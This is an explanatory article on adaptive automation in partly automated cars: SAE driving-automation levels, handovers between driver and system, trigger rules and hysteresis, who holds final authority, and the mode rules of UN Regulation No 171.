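# Adaptive automation in partly automated cars: how control switches between driver and system, and why the switch is hazardous

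## Levels of driving automation and the driver's job at each

Driving automation is the use of hardware and software to do part or all of the work of driving continuously. Many cars on sale can hold their lane, keep their distance from the car ahead and brake in a queue, but they still need a driver. Depending on the system, the driver must watch the road the whole time or may look away until the car signals them to take over. Control therefore passes between driver and system during a trip, usually because the driver presses a button or a pedal, and sometimes because the car has reached conditions that its system cannot handle. In some designs, called adaptive automation, the system changes its share of the work according to the driver's state or the traffic. Each change transfers part of the driving between driver and system while the car is travelling at speed, and there may be a moment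 when neither is doing it.

Engineers, regulators and carmakers use a scale of six levels, numbered 0 to 5, to describe how the driver and the system divide the work of driving. SAE International, an engineering association, first issued the scale in January 2014 as J3016. SAE largely adopted levels from the German Federal Highway Research Institute and added one at the top. SAE and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) jointly wrote *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which was the reference text for five years.

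SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) replaced that edition in September 2026. It keeps the six levels and still defines them by who does what. The most visible change is the label on each level. Level 2 was called "partial driving automation"; its new label includes the driver's duty to supervise continually and step in when needed. SAE cautions that these labels are not the definitions. A successor to the joint edition, ISO's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is in preparation. The German standards body lists it as a committee draft in DIN's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*.

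### The parts of the driving task

SAE International's J3016 defines the dynamic driving task as everything a driver does in real time to move a vehicle through traffic, from tiny steering corrections to the decision to overtake. It divides the task into six subtasks: steering, controlling speed, monitoring the surroundings, responding to what happens there, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others with lights, horn or gestures. It excludes decisions about whether, when and by what route to travel.

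The levels depend mainly on whether the driver or the system handles steering, speed control and watching the road. J3016 treats watching the road as one job that runs from detecting an object or event to responding to it. If a ball rolls out between two parked cars, for example, the driver or the system must detect it, recognise it as a ball, prepare for the child who may follow, and brake.

The fallback is a further job, needed only when the automation fails or the car leaves the conditions it was designed for. The driver or the system must then either keep driving or bring the car to a stable stop. SAE separates the fallback from the driving task because being able to do one doesn't guarantee being able to do the other. For example, a system that drives competently for an hour may still be unable to cope if its radar fails.

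| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Operating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2: supervised system | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3: conditional automation | System | System | Driver, on request or on an evident fault | Limited |
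| 4: high automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5: full automation | System | System | System | Wherever a person could reasonably drive |

Level 0 includes cars with some automated features. A car with automatic emergency braking is still at Level 0 because the brakes act only briefly and don't change the driver's role. A car with conventional cruise control, which holds a set speed without responding to the vehicle in front, is also at Level 0. Adaptive cruise control does respond to that vehicle, which puts it at Level 1. Waymo's driverless taxi service is a familiar example of Level 4. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026) starts from that example to explain why Level 5 is so hard to reach.

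### Between Level 2 and Level 3

Level 2 and Level 3 systems can feel much the same to the driver, because both steer and brake for the car in front, and may do so smoothly for many miles. But the driver must monitor the road at Level 2, while the system monitors it at Level 3.

A Level 2 feature does some monitoring itself, because it has to detect a lane or another car to follow it. But SAE International states that a driver must supervise the feature because there are events it cannot recognise or respond to. The feature cannot warn the driver of an event it cannot recognise, so the driver has to notice, for instance, that the car is closing on the vehicle ahead in a bend, and brake. The driver must be able to take over the whole driving task immediately.

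At Level 3 the system does all the monitoring within its operating conditions, so the person behind the wheel, whom SAE calls a "fallback-ready user", need not supervise it. The user need only stay receptive, which SAE compares to being able to notice a fire alarm without having monitored it beforehand. This rules out sleeping. In the car, the alarm is the takeover request, which signals that the driver must resume control. A Level 3 system keeps driving for at least several seconds after giving it. The user should also respond to some faults without a request, such as a burst front tyre, which can be felt as the car pulls to one side, but is not expected to notice that the glass has fallen out of a door mirror.

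*Levels of Automation*, an undated chart for the public from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, captions Levels 0 to 2 "You drive, you monitor". It captions Level 3 "System drives", but adds that the person must be available to take over upon request.

The law also separates Level 2 from Level 3. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) governs Level 2 systems and is administered by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle rules many countries apply. Under it, the driver stays responsible throughout, and only systems at Levels 3 to 5 may permit the driver to disengage from driving. Those higher levels are now getting their own rules. China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026) reports that a first global technical regulation on automated driving systems was formally approved in June 2026. TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard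 public* (2026) reports that China has since published the final text of its first mandatory safety standard for Levels 3 and 4. Some carmakers, however, have withdrawn their Level 3 products.

The line between Level 2 and Level 3 is clearly defined but harder to keep to in a car. UNECE acknowledges in the introduction to its regulation that the better a Level 2 system performs, the more its driver is likely to trust it and the less closely that driver will supervise it, even to the point of mistaking it for full automation. Better steering and smoother braking make supervision feel unnecessary, but they do not move a system from Level 2 to Level 3, because the driver still has to catch whatever the system misses.

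### Operating conditions and system boundaries

*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) reports that researchers and practitioners agree that current systems cannot realistically handle every traffic situation a human driver can. Manufacturers therefore design each feature for particular roads, speeds, weather and traffic, a set of conditions known as its "operational design domain".

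The operating conditions for an automated driving feature can be narrow. In one example from SAE International, a feature works only on motorways, in slow traffic, in fair weather, with good lane markings and no roadworks. In another, a vehicle runs only inside a military base, by daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. All the conditions must be met at once, so if it starts to snow, the first feature is outside its operating conditions even if the traffic is slow and the markings are good.

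A level therefore means little without the conditions the system is designed for. Driverless airport shuttles, which have run for decades on fixed tracks behind barriers, count as Level 4. A Level 3 system that handles open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to engineer. For this reason, SAE insists that the levels are categories, not a ranking of merit or sophistication.

The system boundary is the point at which the operating conditions end and the driver can no longer rely on the system. Some boundaries are fixed, such as the end of a motorway, and a map can show them in advance. Others depend on changing conditions, such as the onset of rain. Not every lapse in conditions is a boundary. SAE describes a Level 3 feature that needs visible lane lines and reaches a short stretch where they have worn away. It continues by using its map or following the car ahead. When the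 lines later disappear for longer, the feature issues a takeover request.

Level 3 and 4 features must monitor their own limits and not operate beyond them. SAE's definitions of Levels 1 and 2 do not include this requirement, and leave the driver to judge whether a feature suits the road. UNECE expects a Level 2 system to respond to the limits it detects, but warns that the system may fail to recognise certain environmental conditions. The driver of a supervised system may therefore have to notice without help that it has reached a limit.

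### One trip, several levels

A single car can have features at several levels. SAE gives the example of a car with adaptive cruise control at Level 1, motorway assistance at Level 2, a traffic-jam feature at Level 3 and automated valet parking at Level 4.

A driver leaves home at Level 0, doing everything herself. On the motorway she turns on adaptive cruise control (Level 1), and a minute later she adds automatic steering (Level 2). She may now take her feet off the pedals, but she must keep watching the road. Ten miles later, traffic slows to a crawl and the car prompts her to turn on its traffic-jam feature (Level 3). She turns it on and starts to read her messages.

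When the jam clears, the car reaches a system boundary, because slow traffic was one of the feature's operating conditions, and it issues a takeover request. She puts the phone down and drives by hand at Level 0 before switching the Level 2 assistance back on. At some roadworks the lane lines disappear, so the steering support stops while the speed control keeps working. In UNECE's terms, the system has temporarily fallen from Level 2 to Level 1. The steering support resumes when the lines return after the roadworks. She turns everything off at her exit, and at the office she gets out and leaves the car to park itself at Level 4.

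The level of automation changed nine times in one commute, mostly by her choice. The end of the jam forced one change, and the car warned her about it. At the roadworks, the automated steering switched off and later came back on without her deciding it. In between, the car continued to keep its distance from the vehicle in front.

### The level by design and the level in use

The expression "a Level 3 car" is loose because levels apply to individual features, and the level in use depends on which feature is switched on. SAE International keeps this rule in the 2026 edition. In the commuter's case, the car operated at Level 3 for perhaps fifteen minutes.

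A feature's level also reflects the intention of the manufacturer, which assigns it. SAE International holds that no test or set of tests could conclusively establish the level. The level defines the role each party should play, whether or not they play it. A driver who stares at a phone while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver, and a person who falls asleep at Level 3 is still the fallback-ready user, though unable to take over while asleep. A prototype intended for Level 4 does not become Level 2 because a test driver sits in it with a hand near the wheel. SAE also rejects fractional levels such as "Level 2.5" because they would make it less clear who is responsible for which job.

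All this is sensible for a classification, but it limits what the classification can prove. A Level 2 classification means that the driver ought to be watching the road, but only observation can show whether drivers do. Drivers may not even know what each level requires of them. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026), which covers the history and critics of J3016, points out that the scale has spread to the media and the wider public, but its language makes no allowance for readers who are not technical experts. SAE has introduced new labels to make the differences between levels easier to understand, which may help.

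### Four ways a change can go wrong

At Level 3, SAE expects the driver to give a "timely" response to a takeover request. For example, a commuter using her phone in a traffic jam might have a few seconds to put it down, look up and take the wheel when the jam clears. If she needs longer, the car might stop in its lane, if its manufacturer has provided for that. SAE's J3016 standard does not require a Level 3 feature to bring the car to a safe stop in every case.

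**The driver responds wrongly.** A quick response can still be the wrong one, such as a swerve into an occupied lane. SAE also asks that the response be "appropriate", and choosing an appropriate one takes what human-factors researchers call situation awareness, an understanding of what is around the car and what is about to happen. A driver who looks up from a screen may see the lorry ahead at once but take the wheel before realising that it is slowing, or that a motorcycle has drawn alongside.

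**The driver does not know that a change has happened.** At the roadworks the commuter lost steering support but kept speed control. If she had missed the change, she would have believed that the car was still steering. Researchers call this false belief mode confusion. It can also follow a change she made herself. After reading her messages safely at Level 3, she might pick up the phone again at Level 2, where the car steers and brakes just as it did before.

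A supervised system that fails to recognise an obstacle drives on without issuing a takeover request. The driver's own watching is then the only safeguard, and UNECE expects it to weaken as systems improve. Even at Level 3, a suspension part may break without triggering a takeover request, and SAE then relies on the person in the seat to feel that something is wrong and take over unprompted.

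## Adaptive automation: who changes the level, and what triggers the change

On the commute, the driver made most of the level changes herself. Researchers call automation adaptable if only the human can change its level, and adaptive if the system can change it too. One car can have both kinds. For example, the driver chooses when to switch on the steering assistance, but the emergency brakes come on automatically. A review by the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, lists poor task performance and high workload as typical triggers for adaptive automation.

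A change that the driver did not choose is not necessarily adaptive in the stricter sense researchers use. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) gives the example of pilots who must land by hand because strong winds have forced them onto a runway without equipment for automatic landing. The work has moved from machine to human, but not under a rule meant to improve safety or even out the pilots' workload. The steering support that dropped out at the roadworks is similar, because it would have stopped however busy the driver was.

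### From the cockpit to the car

Designers used to divide the work between people and machines once, before anyone operated the equipment. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a list of what each did better, which favoured people for improvising and judgement and machines for quick responses and repetitive routine. Inagaki describes two cruder methods, in which designers automate everything that technology allows and leave the operator the rest, or automate whatever is cheaper to automate. All three methods assign each job permanently, but an operator who outperforms the machine in the first hour may be too tired to do so in the eighth. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) warns that automating whenever feasible may harm the overall capacity to respond. It also warns against turning an active controller into a passive monitor whom society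 still holds responsible, a description that fits the driver of a supervised system.

Adaptive automation emerged in 1974 from a US Air Force project at the University of Illinois on artificial intelligence in the cockpit. The engineers at first cared mainly about getting the technology to work. Then they found situations in which the pilot's and the computer's actions were each reasonable but conflicted. William Rouse, one of the researchers, later recalled their frustration with lists like Fitts's, which assign each job to either the human or the machine, even though either could often do it acceptably.

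*Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) quotes Rouse's recollection that pilots' comments on the idea in 1974–75 ranged "from thoughtful cautions to outright ridicule". By 1987 he found them positive but still conservative. Parasuraman and colleagues, writing for the US Navy, argued that fixed automation can leave pilots less aware of what the aircraft is doing and out of practice at flying it. With adaptive automation, a pilot could keep control of a process while the workload was moderate and hand it to the system when the workload peaked. They conceded that nobody had yet reliably shown this to work in the laboratory, the simulator or the cockpit.

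Mark Scerbo and colleagues later compiled a guide to the physiological signals that might trigger a change. Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, combined adaptive automation with intermediate levels of automation, which keep the operator involved by leaving them part of the job. Inagaki, Furukawa and Itoh (2005), in *Human Interaction with Adaptive Automation*, treated adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping support as adaptive systems already in use in cars. But Inagaki had earlier cautioned that a design for aircraft would not simply transfer to cars, because drivers are not always well trained and may not fully understand the automation in their own vehicles.

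### Trading control and sharing it

The driver and system trade control when they take turns performing a function, and share control when both work on it at once. Inagaki, who takes the distinction from the engineer Thomas Sheridan, describes three forms of sharing. The machine can amplify the human's effort, as power steering does. It can lighten the work, as when a lane-keeping system adds a little force to the driver's steering. Or the two can split the job, with the driver steering while the system controls the speed.

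Lu, Happee and colleagues (2016), in *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving*, represent both arrangements with switches and weights. In a simplified version for steering,

steering angle = (driver's weight × driver's target) + (system's weight × system's target).

When control is traded, one party has a weight of 1 and the other has a weight of 0, whereas when control is shared, both weights are above 0. If the driver wants to steer 4 degrees left, the system wants to go straight and each has a weight of 0.5, the wheels turn 2 degrees left. If the system's weight rises to 0.8 and the driver's falls to 0.2, they turn 0.8 degrees. Most of the control has then shifted to the system without any single moment of handover. Lu and colleagues point out that the SAE levels don't cover this, because they allocate each job to either the driver or the system.

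Muslim and Itoh (2018), in *A theoretical framework for designing human-centered automotive automation systems*, apply the distinction to adaptive systems in cars. In adaptive sharing, the system's contribution varies with the situation, but the driver stays in charge. In adaptive trading, final authority can also pass to the system. A collision-avoidance system might begin by adding to the driver's braking or steering. If her response is still too weak, the system briefly takes full control, and she may not be able to override it.

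### Six kinds of transition

Lu and de Winter's earlier scheme, in *A review and framework of control authority transitions in automated driving* (2015), sorted transitions by who starts them and who is in control afterwards. Lu and colleagues then added a third criterion, whether the transition has to happen, which gives six types.

| Who starts it | Optional or mandatory | Who is in control afterwards | Example |
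|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Optional | Driver | She turns off adaptive cruise control on a quiet motorway |
| Driver | Mandatory | Driver | She notices that the automation has failed without warning, and takes over |
| Driver | Optional | Automation | She turns on adaptive cruise control on a quiet motorway |
| Driver | Mandatory | Automation | She feels a heart attack coming on and engages the system |
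| Automation | Mandatory | Driver | The system reaches a limit and issues a takeover request |
| Automation | Mandatory | Automation | The driver fails to react to a car ahead, and the emergency brakes come on |

Transitions that the automation initiates are never optional, because it follows rules and has no preferences. Prompting the driver does not count as initiating a transition, so when the commuter's car offered its traffic-jam feature and she accepted, she initiated the transition.

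When the driver or the system starts a transition and ends up in control, that party has usually prepared for it. A driver who turns off her cruise control, for example, already has a foot near the pedals. The risk is greater when one party starts the transition and the other has to drive, because the other may not be ready. This happens when a driver switches the system on in snow that it cannot handle. It also happens with every takeover request, when the system starts the transition and the driver has to take control. Lu and colleagues suggest that this is why simulator researchers have studied that type of transition so heavily.

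### What triggers a change

Every adaptive system needs a rule for which readings change the level of automation. The simplest rules depend on a critical event, such as a missile coming within a set distance of a fighter aircraft, or a car being about to hit an obstacle. If the event occurs while the human is performing the function, the automation takes over. In automatic emergency braking, for example, sensors measure the distance to the obstacle and the closing speed, and the system brakes when too little time remains before a collision. A milder version prepares the action and waits for approval. In one mode of the Aegis combat system on warships, the computer gets the weapon ready, but the operator has to press the fire button.

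Event rules are comparatively easy to build because they need no theory of the driver, but they don't account for the driver's actual workload. A rule may fire for a driver who has seen the obstacle and is already steering round it, and do nothing for one on an empty road who is struggling with a screaming child. Parasuraman and colleagues add that even a small set of rules may interact in ways nobody foresaw.

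Poor driving performance can trigger a change in the level of automation. The system tracks the driver's lane position, distance from the car ahead and braking, and compares each with what the road requires. In Muslim and Itoh's proposed design, a driver who drifts out of her lane first feels a guiding force on the wheel. If that is not enough, the system takes over the steering while she keeps control of the pedals.

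Such a rule tends to fire late, because performance suffers only once the driver is in difficulty. It can also fire during a deliberate manoeuvre, since moving to the edge of the lane to give a cyclist room looks much like nodding off. Once the system is steering, the driver's own steering can't be measured, so the same rule can't be used to decide when she is fit to take over again. One way to reduce the delay is to use an earlier sign of difficulty. Inagaki cites an experiment in which David Kaber and Jennifer Riley used worsening performance on a secondary task to trigger help with the main one.

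Physiological signals such as heart rate, pupil size and the brain's electrical responses can be measured whether or not the driver is touching the controls. The designer first records a profile for each person that links the signals to states such as overload or low vigilance, and the system reallocates work when the live signals match one of these states. The signals can be hard to interpret. A reaction time of 200 milliseconds is fast under most conditions, but a brain response of 15 microvolts means little without details of the recording. Heart-rate variability may change for several reasons, only some of which mean that the driver needs help. Parasuraman and colleagues also note that a driver or pilot may be overloaded in one respect and not in others. A driver who is fully occupied with visual tasks may still cope well with spoken information, and a rule that does not distinguish between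 the two will relieve her of work she could manage.

A simpler sign of the driver's state is where she is looking. A camera tracks her eyes, and the system triggers a change in the automation level when they have been off the road for too long. It may classify a careful look over the shoulder before a lane change as distraction, and it misses a driver who is lost in thought while staring straight ahead.

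A workload model can predict when a driver will be overloaded without measuring her, by adding up the demands of her tasks and comparing the total with her capacity. One influential basis for such models is the psychologist Christopher Wickens's multiple-resource theory, which holds that tasks interfere when they draw on the same mental resource. Suppose a designer sets visual capacity at 10 units, the visual demand of joining a motorway at 7, and that of reading a navigation screen at 5. The total of 12 exceeds capacity, so the system takes over speed control. If the directions are spoken instead, the visual demand stays at 7 and the driver keeps control of speed.

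The rule can act early, since a map can show the junction a mile ahead. But if the capacity of 10 describes an average driver, the rule will intervene when a skilled driver doesn't need help and won't always intervene when a tired one does. Researchers are now trying to model how drivers respond as conditions change. In *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (2025), participants drove a simulated Level 3 car along a city route without a break. Construction zones switched the task between low and high complexity, and the simulator logged each time a driver engaged or disengaged the automation.

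Designers can also combine triggers, as Parasuraman and colleagues recommend considering. Suppose one measure based on steering and another based on heart rate each miss 10% of overloads and give a false alarm in 5% of harmless situations, and that their errors are independent. Requiring both measures to indicate overload cuts false alarms to 0.25% but misses 19% of overloads. Accepting either measure misses only 1% of overloads but gives false alarms in 9.75% of harmless situations. The designer still has to choose between helping too seldom and interfering too often. In a real car, the errors may not be independent, because a rough road could disturb both the steering measure and the pulse sensor.

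### Why one threshold is not enough

Even an accurate measure can make a bad trigger if the level changes whenever the reading crosses a line. Suppose a car scores its driver's workload from 0 to 100 every five seconds. She has adaptive cruise control on (Level 1), and when the score is high the system takes over the steering as well (Level 2). Three possible rules are:

- **Single threshold:** the system steers at 70 or above, and the driver steers below 70.
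- **Two thresholds:** the system starts steering at 75 or above and gives the steering back at 55 or below. In between, nothing changes.
- **Two thresholds and a minimum dwell time:** as above, but at least 20 seconds must pass between changes.

| Time (seconds) | Workload score | Single threshold | Two thresholds | Two thresholds and dwell time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
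| 5 | 71 | System | Driver | Driver |
| 10 | 68 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 15 | 72 | System | Driver | Driver |
| 20 | 69 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 25 | 76 | System | System | System |
| 30 | 54 | Driver | Driver | System |
| 35 | 77 | System | System | System |
| 40 | 66 | Driver | System | System |
| 45 | 61 | Driver | System | System |
| 50 | 58 | Driver | System | System |
| 55 | 53 | Driver | Driver | Driver |

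With a single threshold, steering control changes between driver and system eight times in the first 40 seconds, mostly because of fluctuations of a few points. Two thresholds cut the number of changes over the whole period to four. Engineers call the gap between the thresholds hysteresis, and thermostats use it to keep boilers from switching on and off repeatedly. The dwell time prevents the two extra changes that the brief drop to 54 would still cause, leaving one change in each direction.

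The steering help can also cause flipping by itself. Say a driver's score is a constant 72 without help, and the help lowers it by 15 points. Under the single threshold, the system takes over, her score falls to 57, the system hands back control, her score returns to 72, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. Under the two-threshold rule, a driver at 77 would drop to 62 and the system would keep steering. The gap between the thresholds therefore has to be larger than the drop in score that the help causes. If it is smaller, a dwell time will only slow the flipping.

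The added stability leaves the driver without help at 5 and 15 seconds, when the single threshold would have provided it, and the dwell time delays the return of the steering at 30 seconds. A dwell time must also end early if the driver overrides the system or the lane lines disappear.

Experiments give only rough guidance on how long the interval between switches should be. Inagaki reports one in which a tracking task, where the operator continually corrects an error, switched between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. Switching too often disrupted performance. Another experiment, on flight management, found no such harm. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that harm might be expected because a person returning to a task has to retrieve the mental routine for it, and rapid switching may not leave enough time. None of this research involved driving, so it cannot establish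 whether 20 seconds is right for a car.

### Who should have the final say

Human-centred automation is the widely accepted principle that the human must keep final authority over the machine. On Sheridan's ten-point scale, which is separate from the SAE levels, the computer at point 5 acts only if the human approves. At point 6 it acts unless the human vetoes it within a limited time, and at point 7 it acts first and then informs the human. Inagaki puts the limit of human-centred automation at point 5. Muslim and Itoh object that a system can start without permission and still leave the human with final authority. Cruise control that came on by itself would still leave the driver in charge if she could cancel it with a touch of the brake.

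The argument for letting the machine switch is that people have little time or attention to spare in an emergency. Rouse observed that people who most need help are least able to ask for it; if they could instruct and supervise an aid, they could probably do the job themselves. Some laboratory results support this argument. In experiments that Inagaki reviews, leaving the choice to people worked less well when workload could change abruptly, and tired participants were less likely to turn on automation that they were supposed to use.

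Inagaki's own example is an engine failure during take-off. The pilot should stop below a critical speed and continue above it, but he has only one or two seconds to recognise the alarm, judge it, decide and act. The alarm may be false, and the pilot may misunderstand it. Using a probability model of the losses from wrong and late decisions, Inagaki proved that neither the pilot nor the computer should always have authority. The pilot should have it well below the critical speed, but the computer should have it very close to that speed if the pilot might hesitate. In a later experiment, a clearer display helped pilots, but switching authority still gave greater accuracy.

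But computers fail too. If the computer decides when to switch, the human may have to keep checking its decisions, which adds work at the worst time. The human's and the computer's control inputs can also conflict. In 1994 an Airbus crashed at Nagoya after the pilot accidentally selected the mode that abandons a landing. He pushed the aircraft down to land, and the autopilot treated his push as a disturbance and pulled up harder. The laboratory evidence is also mixed. In one of the experiments, people managed their other tasks more efficiently when they could decide when to use the automation.

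Muslim and Itoh describe research on two ways to stop a driver from moving into an occupied lane. One stiffened the steering wheel but let the driver push through the resistance, and the other briefly overrode the driver's steering. Overriding prevented collisions more effectively, but drivers preferred the stiffened wheel.

The two sides disagree less than the principle suggests. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted the pilot's consent for practically everything, except where waiting for it would be disastrous. Lu and colleagues make the same exception for drivers. They say the car should act without consent only if the human would otherwise get hurt, as when a driver has a heart attack. Muslim and Itoh call the point where the exception begins the "authority threshold" and tie it to the time left before a collision, but they leave its value to future research.

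The exception makes sense for emergency braking, where asking the driver first would use up the time available. It does not justify a sudden handover to the driver. Almost every argument for machine authority concerns situations that the machine can handle and the person cannot. At a system boundary, the machine can't handle the situation, and the driver has to take over, possibly while looking elsewhere.

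### Adaptive against fixed automation on the road

Driving experiments suggest that it matters a great deal whether control switches to the driver or to the automation. In *Adaptive automation*, Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter (2018) used an eye tracker in a driving simulator to switch steering between the driver and the automation when a visual task distracted the driver. In the "Backup" condition, drivers steered and the automation took over while they were distracted. In the "Forced" condition, the automation steered until the driver was distracted, and then the driver had to steer. In a third condition, drivers steered manually throughout.

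Backup gave better driving performance than Forced or manual driving, and participants rated its workload the lowest. They also accepted it more readily than Forced, which produced larger maximum deviations from the intended path. Both adaptive conditions used the same trigger, so the sensor cannot explain the difference. The low-fidelity simulator and imperfect eye tracker limit how well the result applies to real roads. The experiment also had no condition in which the automation steered throughout, so it cannot show that Backup would outperform continuous automation.

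In a more direct comparison with a fixed rule, Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014) had a simulated Level 3 car return control either after six minutes or when the driver looked away from the centre of the road. Drivers performed better overall with the fixed interval. This is evidence against handing back control to make people pay attention, at least when the trigger is a sign of inattention.

There is less evidence for physiological triggers. In *Adaptive Automation in Driving*, a master's thesis at the University of Groningen, Berends used physiological measures to reallocate control in a simulator while a second task varied the workload. The adaptation appeared to influence how people drove, but only at some levels of workload.

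Little of this has reached cars on sale. Muslim and Itoh acknowledge that nobody has tested their proposals experimentally. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), which adapts the length of the warning before a takeover, is based on simulator work. The adaptive functions that drivers do use mostly follow simple rules, such as emergency braking when a collision is close. The traffic-jam assistants that Lu and colleagues described in 2016 also followed a simple rule: they could disengage when the driver's hands had been off the wheel for 10 to 30 seconds, depending on the manufacturer. Like the Forced condition, this rule gives the steering to the driver just when there is reason to doubt that she is ready.

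## The modes of a supervised system and how drivers lose track of them

Many small rules determine whether a supervised system is helping at a given moment. Under one such rule, a traffic-jam assistant disengages when the driver lets go of the wheel. UN Regulation No 171 contains most of these rules for Level 2 systems, so it is a useful specification to go through step by step. UNECE brought it into force in September 2024 and has since adopted two series of amendments, the first of which added states that a driver needs to tell apart.

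### Off, active and standing by

A system that is off cannot help with steering or speed. When it is on, the driver has asked for help but may not be getting any. The system is active if it is producing steering or speed commands, and standing by if it is not.

A system on standby is passive if nothing prevents it from becoming active. It is inactive if its checks indicate that it is outside its boundaries, or if some other condition, such as an unfastened seat belt, prevents activation. The two states may look the same to the driver, since the car isn't assisting her in either.

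These definitions depend on the system's own assessment of its conditions. UNECE defines an active system as one that "considers itself" to be within its boundaries and is assisting. A system that has failed to detect fog is therefore still active, and its display will show it as active.

Each feature also has its own mode. The steering support can be standing by while the speed control is active and the lane-change feature is off. Two features, steering and speed, with four states each (off, passive, inactive and active), give 16 possible combinations, though a manufacturer may rule some out. One combination gives full Level 2 support, six have only one feature active, and nine have neither active. The six partial combinations cause much of the trouble, because the car is still visibly steering or controlling its speed.

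### What moves the system from one mode to another

The original version of the regulation covers the following events.

| Event | What happens |
|---|---|
| The driver starts the car | The system is off, whatever she chose on her last trip |
| She switches the system on | It becomes active if all its conditions hold, and otherwise stands by |
| She switches it off | It goes off, and no other system may automatically carry on steering or controlling speed |
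| She brakes harder than the system | Speed control gives way and returns only after a separate action from her |
| She accelerates harder than the system | Speed control gives way, then resumes |
| She steers | Steering support gives way to an effort of at most 50 newtons |
| The system detects that it has passed a boundary | The system or feature stands by and notifies her immediately |
| Another condition lapses, such as the seat belt | The system or feature stands by or goes off |
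| The whole system fails | It withdraws its help, goes off and shows a failure warning |
| Some features fail | The others may continue, and a display shows what is left or missing |
| The emergency brakes stop the car | Speed control does not resume without input from her |

The driver must deliberately switch the system on, but it becomes active only if other conditions are also met. She must be in her seat with her belt fastened, and the system must be able to monitor whether she is paying attention. The system must not have detected a failure that affects safety or a breach of its boundaries, and the car's other required safety systems, such as emergency braking, must be working.

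UNECE requires a deliberate action to switch a system from off to on, but has no such general requirement for going from standby to active. This is why the steering support on the commute came back by itself after the roadworks. If a fault had switched the system off, the driver would have had to switch it on again herself. The steering wheel would have felt the same to her either way when the support stopped.

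The rule that switching off must return full control to the driver is sensible. Without it, a driver who pressed the button to cancel Level 2 support might drop into ordinary cruise control, with the car holding its speed while she thought she had taken over completely.

### Taking over with a pedal or the wheel

A driver can override the system without changing its mode, because the system may stay active provided that her input has priority while it lasts. Braking overrides only the features that control speed, and steering overrides only the features that steer. The regulation does not require either input to cancel the other set of features, so a manufacturer may let steering support continue after she brakes, or speed control continue after she steers. Tesla's owner's manuals have described the second arrangement, in which turning the wheel cancels automatic steering but leaves cruise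 control on.

The three overrides also end differently. After the driver accelerates, the speed control must resume automatically, using the current maximum speed. After she brakes, the original rules require that it not resume until she acts. The override clause for steering does not specify whether support returns when she relaxes her grip, so cars may differ.

Fifty newtons at the rim of the wheel is roughly the weight of a five-litre bottle of water, so the limit ensures that a driver can always overpower the system without great strength. Designers can set the threshold lower. A very low threshold makes the system easy to override in an emergency, but also easy to override by accident, with a knee or while reaching for a drink. A high threshold prevents these unintended overrides, but the driver then needs more force when she means to take over. UNECE allows one compromise, in which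 the driver can make small corrections, such as steering round a pothole, without ending the support.

### What happens at a boundary

When a system detects that it has passed a boundary, it must switch to standby, notify the driver immediately and withdraw its help in a way she can control. If it can detect the boundary in advance, it must notify her "with appropriate lead time", which the original regulation does not specify in seconds. The manufacturer must also have a strategy to prevent rapid switching between standby and active modes. UNECE does not prescribe a method, but the two thresholds and minimum dwell time described earlier would be one option.

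A small calculation shows why controllable withdrawal matters. Suppose a car is travelling at 110 km/h round a motorway bend with a radius of one kilometre. The car is 1.8 metres wide and sits in the middle of a lane 3.6 metres wide, so it has 0.9 metres to spare on each side. To stay in the lane it needs a sideways acceleration of about 0.93 metres per second squared. If all steering stops at once and the car runs straight on, the distance it drifts after *t* seconds is

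drift = ½ × 0.93 × *t*²

and it reaches the lane line after about 1.4 seconds. If the support instead fades evenly to nothing over four seconds, the drift grows with the cube of time at first, and the car reaches the line after about 2.9 seconds. The driver has twice as long.

However, drivers may not realise that steering assistance is fading until the car is well off centre, whereas a wheel that suddenly goes slack is alarming but hard to miss. The more gradually the assistance fades, the more drivers depend on the notice that it is being withdrawn.

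That notice can be silent. UNECE lets manufacturers use visual, audible or tactile signals, alone or in a suitable combination, so a small change of icon may be enough to show that the steering support is now on standby. A stricter rule applies when the system has reached certain limits, the driver is not steering and the car is already leaving its lane, with a front tyre starting to cross the marking. The system must then avoid a sudden loss of support, keep helping as far as it can, and add a sound or vibration to the visual warning.

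All these duties depend on the system recognising the boundary. UNECE says only that a system "shall aim to" detect its boundaries, a phrase it uses instead of "shall" for things that may not always be achievable. The manufacturer must list the declared boundaries that its system cannot detect and satisfy the approval authority that this does not make the system unsafe. It must also describe how the system behaves if it stays active beyond its boundaries. UNECE therefore accepts that a car may pass a limit without changing its display or notifying the driver, and addresses this only through paperwork at approval.

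### Hands-free driving and manoeuvres the car starts itself

The original regulation required the driver to keep her hands on the wheel, and required the system to prompt her to put them back if she took them off for more than a few seconds. It allowed lane changes that she started or confirmed, but left blank the clauses on manoeuvres started by the system.

UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 171 de las Naciones Unidas* (2025), which includes the first series of amendments, took effect on 26 September 2025 and allows both hands-free driving and system-initiated manoeuvres. On motorways, at up to 130 km/h, a system no longer has to ask the driver to hold the wheel. The driver must still watch the road, and at higher speeds the car must warn her sooner if she looks away. BMW was the first manufacturer in Germany, and possibly in the world, to gain approval for a hands-off system under the regulation,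 according to Robotics and Automation News (2025).

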